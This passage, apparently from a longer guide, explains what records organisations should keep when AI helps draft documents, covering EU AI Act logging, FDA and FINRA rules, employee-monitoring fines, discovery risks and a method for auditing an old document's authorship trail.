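The AI Act imposes record-keeping duties on high-risk systems. Many of these are used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission's *Article 12* says that high-risk systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their life. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* says that organisations using the systems must do the same, unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

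None of these duties has started yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) starts them on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

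The engineer's chatbot would probably not be high-risk, even though the report is about safety. Gowling WLG's *Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems* explains that classification depends heavily on a system's intended purpose. Under the 2026 regulation, a system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which excludes tools meant solely to assist users.

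A log that satisfies the Act may still contain little evidence of authorship. It has to help people spot risks and monitor the system, but the Act doesn't expressly require it to preserve prompts and drafts. It must identify the people who verified the results only when the system is used for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Six months is also a short time to keep evidence for a lawsuit. A log from 3 March could lawfully be deleted by early September.

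### Human review of published text

Since 2 August 2026, organisations in the EU have had to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The label is not required if the text has had human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it.

Under the European Commission's Code, a signatory relying on this exception must give the name, role and contact details of whoever holds that responsibility, and describe the staff and procedures it uses for review. It does not have to record each review. Media companies that already follow professional standards can rely on their existing procedures.

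The guidelines that the European Commission (2026) issued in July require someone with relevant knowledge to review the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check its facts. Correcting the spelling or having an editorial policy isn't enough. If AI makes a substantive change after sign-off, the exception no longer applies.

A publisher could therefore follow the Code's rule on records and still be unable to show that anyone had reviewed a particular article. For text that readers may challenge, such as a listed company's sustainability report, the publisher should keep a short review note and the exact version the reviewer approved. Comparing that version with the published one would reveal any later change. The warehouse report falls outside the labelling rule because it went to one client and was never published.

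### Drug makers and securities firms

Since 1997, the US Food and Drug Administration's rules on electronic records, known as Part 11, have required time-stamped audit trails that show who created, changed or deleted a record and that preserve the earlier entries. A signed electronic record must also state what the signature means, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. Other organisations could usefully copy this rule, because readers can't tell from a bare signature on an AI-drafted report whether the signer wrote it or only reviewed or approved it.

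A recent FDA warning letter concerned the more basic duty to review documents before using them. *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) was addressed to a small drug maker in Livonia, Michigan, whose owner told inspectors that the firm had used AI agents to write drug specifications, procedures and master production records. The FDA found that the firm had violated FDA rules by failing to check these documents for accuracy and compliance. When inspectors pointed out that the firm had never validated its manufacturing process, the owner replied that the AI agent had never said this was required.

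According to DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026), the letter was the first time the FDA had cited a drug maker for relying improperly on AI to meet its manufacturing duties. The inspectors also found insects and filth, and the firm had released products without testing them for microbes. If production resumes, the letter requires an authorised person in the firm's quality unit to review and clear anything an AI agent produces for this work.

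The letter doesn't tell the firm to keep its prompts. BioPharm International (2026) infers that AI-assisted drafting needs controlled source material, qualified review, approval by the quality unit, a version history and proof that someone checked the final record before use. Together these would make a nearly complete file, except for the missing prompts and first AI draft.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, suggests in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) that firms consider storing prompts and outputs and tracking which version of a model they used and when. This suggestion is optional, but FINRA's existing record-keeping rules are binding. Plyler (2025) explains in *FINRA highlights trends and risks in member firms' use of GenAI* that a chatbot's message to a customer can count as correspondence or a retail communication,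 which the firm must review and retain.

### Monitoring the writers

A system that records documents can easily end up monitoring employees. PILA's *French supervisory body fines real estate company for excessive employee monitoring* (2025) reports that France's data protection authority fined a property company €40,000 over its monitoring of staff, which included software that detected inactivity from mouse movements. Arthur Cox's *Employee Monitoring at Work* adds that the company had not assessed the risks to employees' rights. In December 2025 Slovenia's authority fined a company and the person responsible a total of €75,474. The GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *RIEDL PRECISION d.o.o* says that their software could track everything an employee did on a work computer, including private messages and audio conversations, without a sufficient legal basis.

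Neither case concerned saved drafts, and a version history of one report is much less intrusive than the monitoring the authorities punished. A keystroke logger that runs all day is closer to that monitoring. None of the three levels includes keystrokes, because matching prompts to saved versions is usually better evidence of authorship and reveals less about the writer's habits. An employer should still tell writers what it keeps, limit who can read it and delete it on schedule. If it wants keystrokes for a few sealed documents, it should assess the privacy risks first and record only while the document is open.

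### Sensitive prompts and misleading records

The other side in a lawsuit can often demand prompts, including foolish ones. The engineer might have typed "Would anyone notice if I said five?" as a joke. Boxer, Delgado and Borneman (2026), in *Defining the Discoverability and Privilege of AI-Generated Materials*, describe an employee who has AI compile a timeline of a difficult negotiation from old emails. Two years later, the company has to hand over the timeline in a lawsuit about the contract. Nobody had checked it, and it contains errors. Boxer et al. suggest asking, "Why do I want this document to exist?"

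Writers can reduce this risk by starting a separate chat for each important document. A request for the load-limit chat is then less likely to expose another client's secrets or the engineer's medical questions. They should also leave out names and figures that the AI doesn't need.

An incomplete record can be worse than none if people trust it. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight, when the evidence they need is a named reviewer with authority to act and a record of what happens when the system misbehaves. Other gaps are just as easy to miss:

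- Shared logins may hide who did what, as they did in one of the French company's own systems.
- A review note may name the reviewer but not the version, so nobody can tell whether the chatbot rewrote the load limit afterwards.
- A firm may keep a timestamp but lose the file it covers.

### The case for keeping less

If a firm produces 2,000 documents a year and one is disputed, the records behind the other 1,999 will never serve as evidence, but a hacker could steal them or a manager could misuse them. The signer is usually responsible for the final text, no matter who wrote it. Records may also help the opponent, as the 5 March timestamp would. On this view, a firm should keep the signed version and routinely delete everything else.

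That is a sound policy for the 1,600 basic documents. It works less well for a report that other people rely on, because deleting the firm's records doesn't delete everyone else's. The owner would still have the five-tonne copy, and the engineer would have lost the prompts and drafts that support the four-tonne figure. The engineer would also find it hard to show that anyone had checked the chatbot's work, which matters in a negligence claim.

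Honest records sometimes harm the person who keeps them. A firm that won't accept that risk can choose shorter retention periods, but it should set them in advance and by type of document. Deleting last year's drafts on schedule is routine, but a firm that deletes the drafts of one report after the platform has collapsed may be destroying evidence.

### Testing the system on an old document

A firm can find many of its gaps in an afternoon:

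1. Pick a document at random from about a year ago, among those that someone outside the firm relied on.
2. Give it to a colleague who had no part in writing it. The colleague may use any stored record but may not ask the author.
3. Have the colleague choose the sentence that would matter most in a dispute and try to answer the questions below about it.
4. For each answer, write down which record supports it and who could have altered that record.

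| Question | What the colleague should look for |
|---|---|
| Composition | The earliest place where these words appear, in a chatbot's reply or a person's draft |
| Direction | The prompt or note that led to the sentence |
| Adoption | The person who approved this sentence, and the version they read |
| Date | Something other than the date typed on the page |
| Integrity | Proof that the recipient's copy matches the firm's |

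Suppose the engineer's firm tries this with an inspection report from the previous January. The colleague finds the signed PDF, 14 saved versions and the email to the client, which establish adoption, date and integrity. But the first saved version is already a complete report, and the chat used to draft it was in the personal account of an inspector who has since left. The firm may never recover that chat, but it can have its inspectors use a company account from now on and export each chat before they sign the report.
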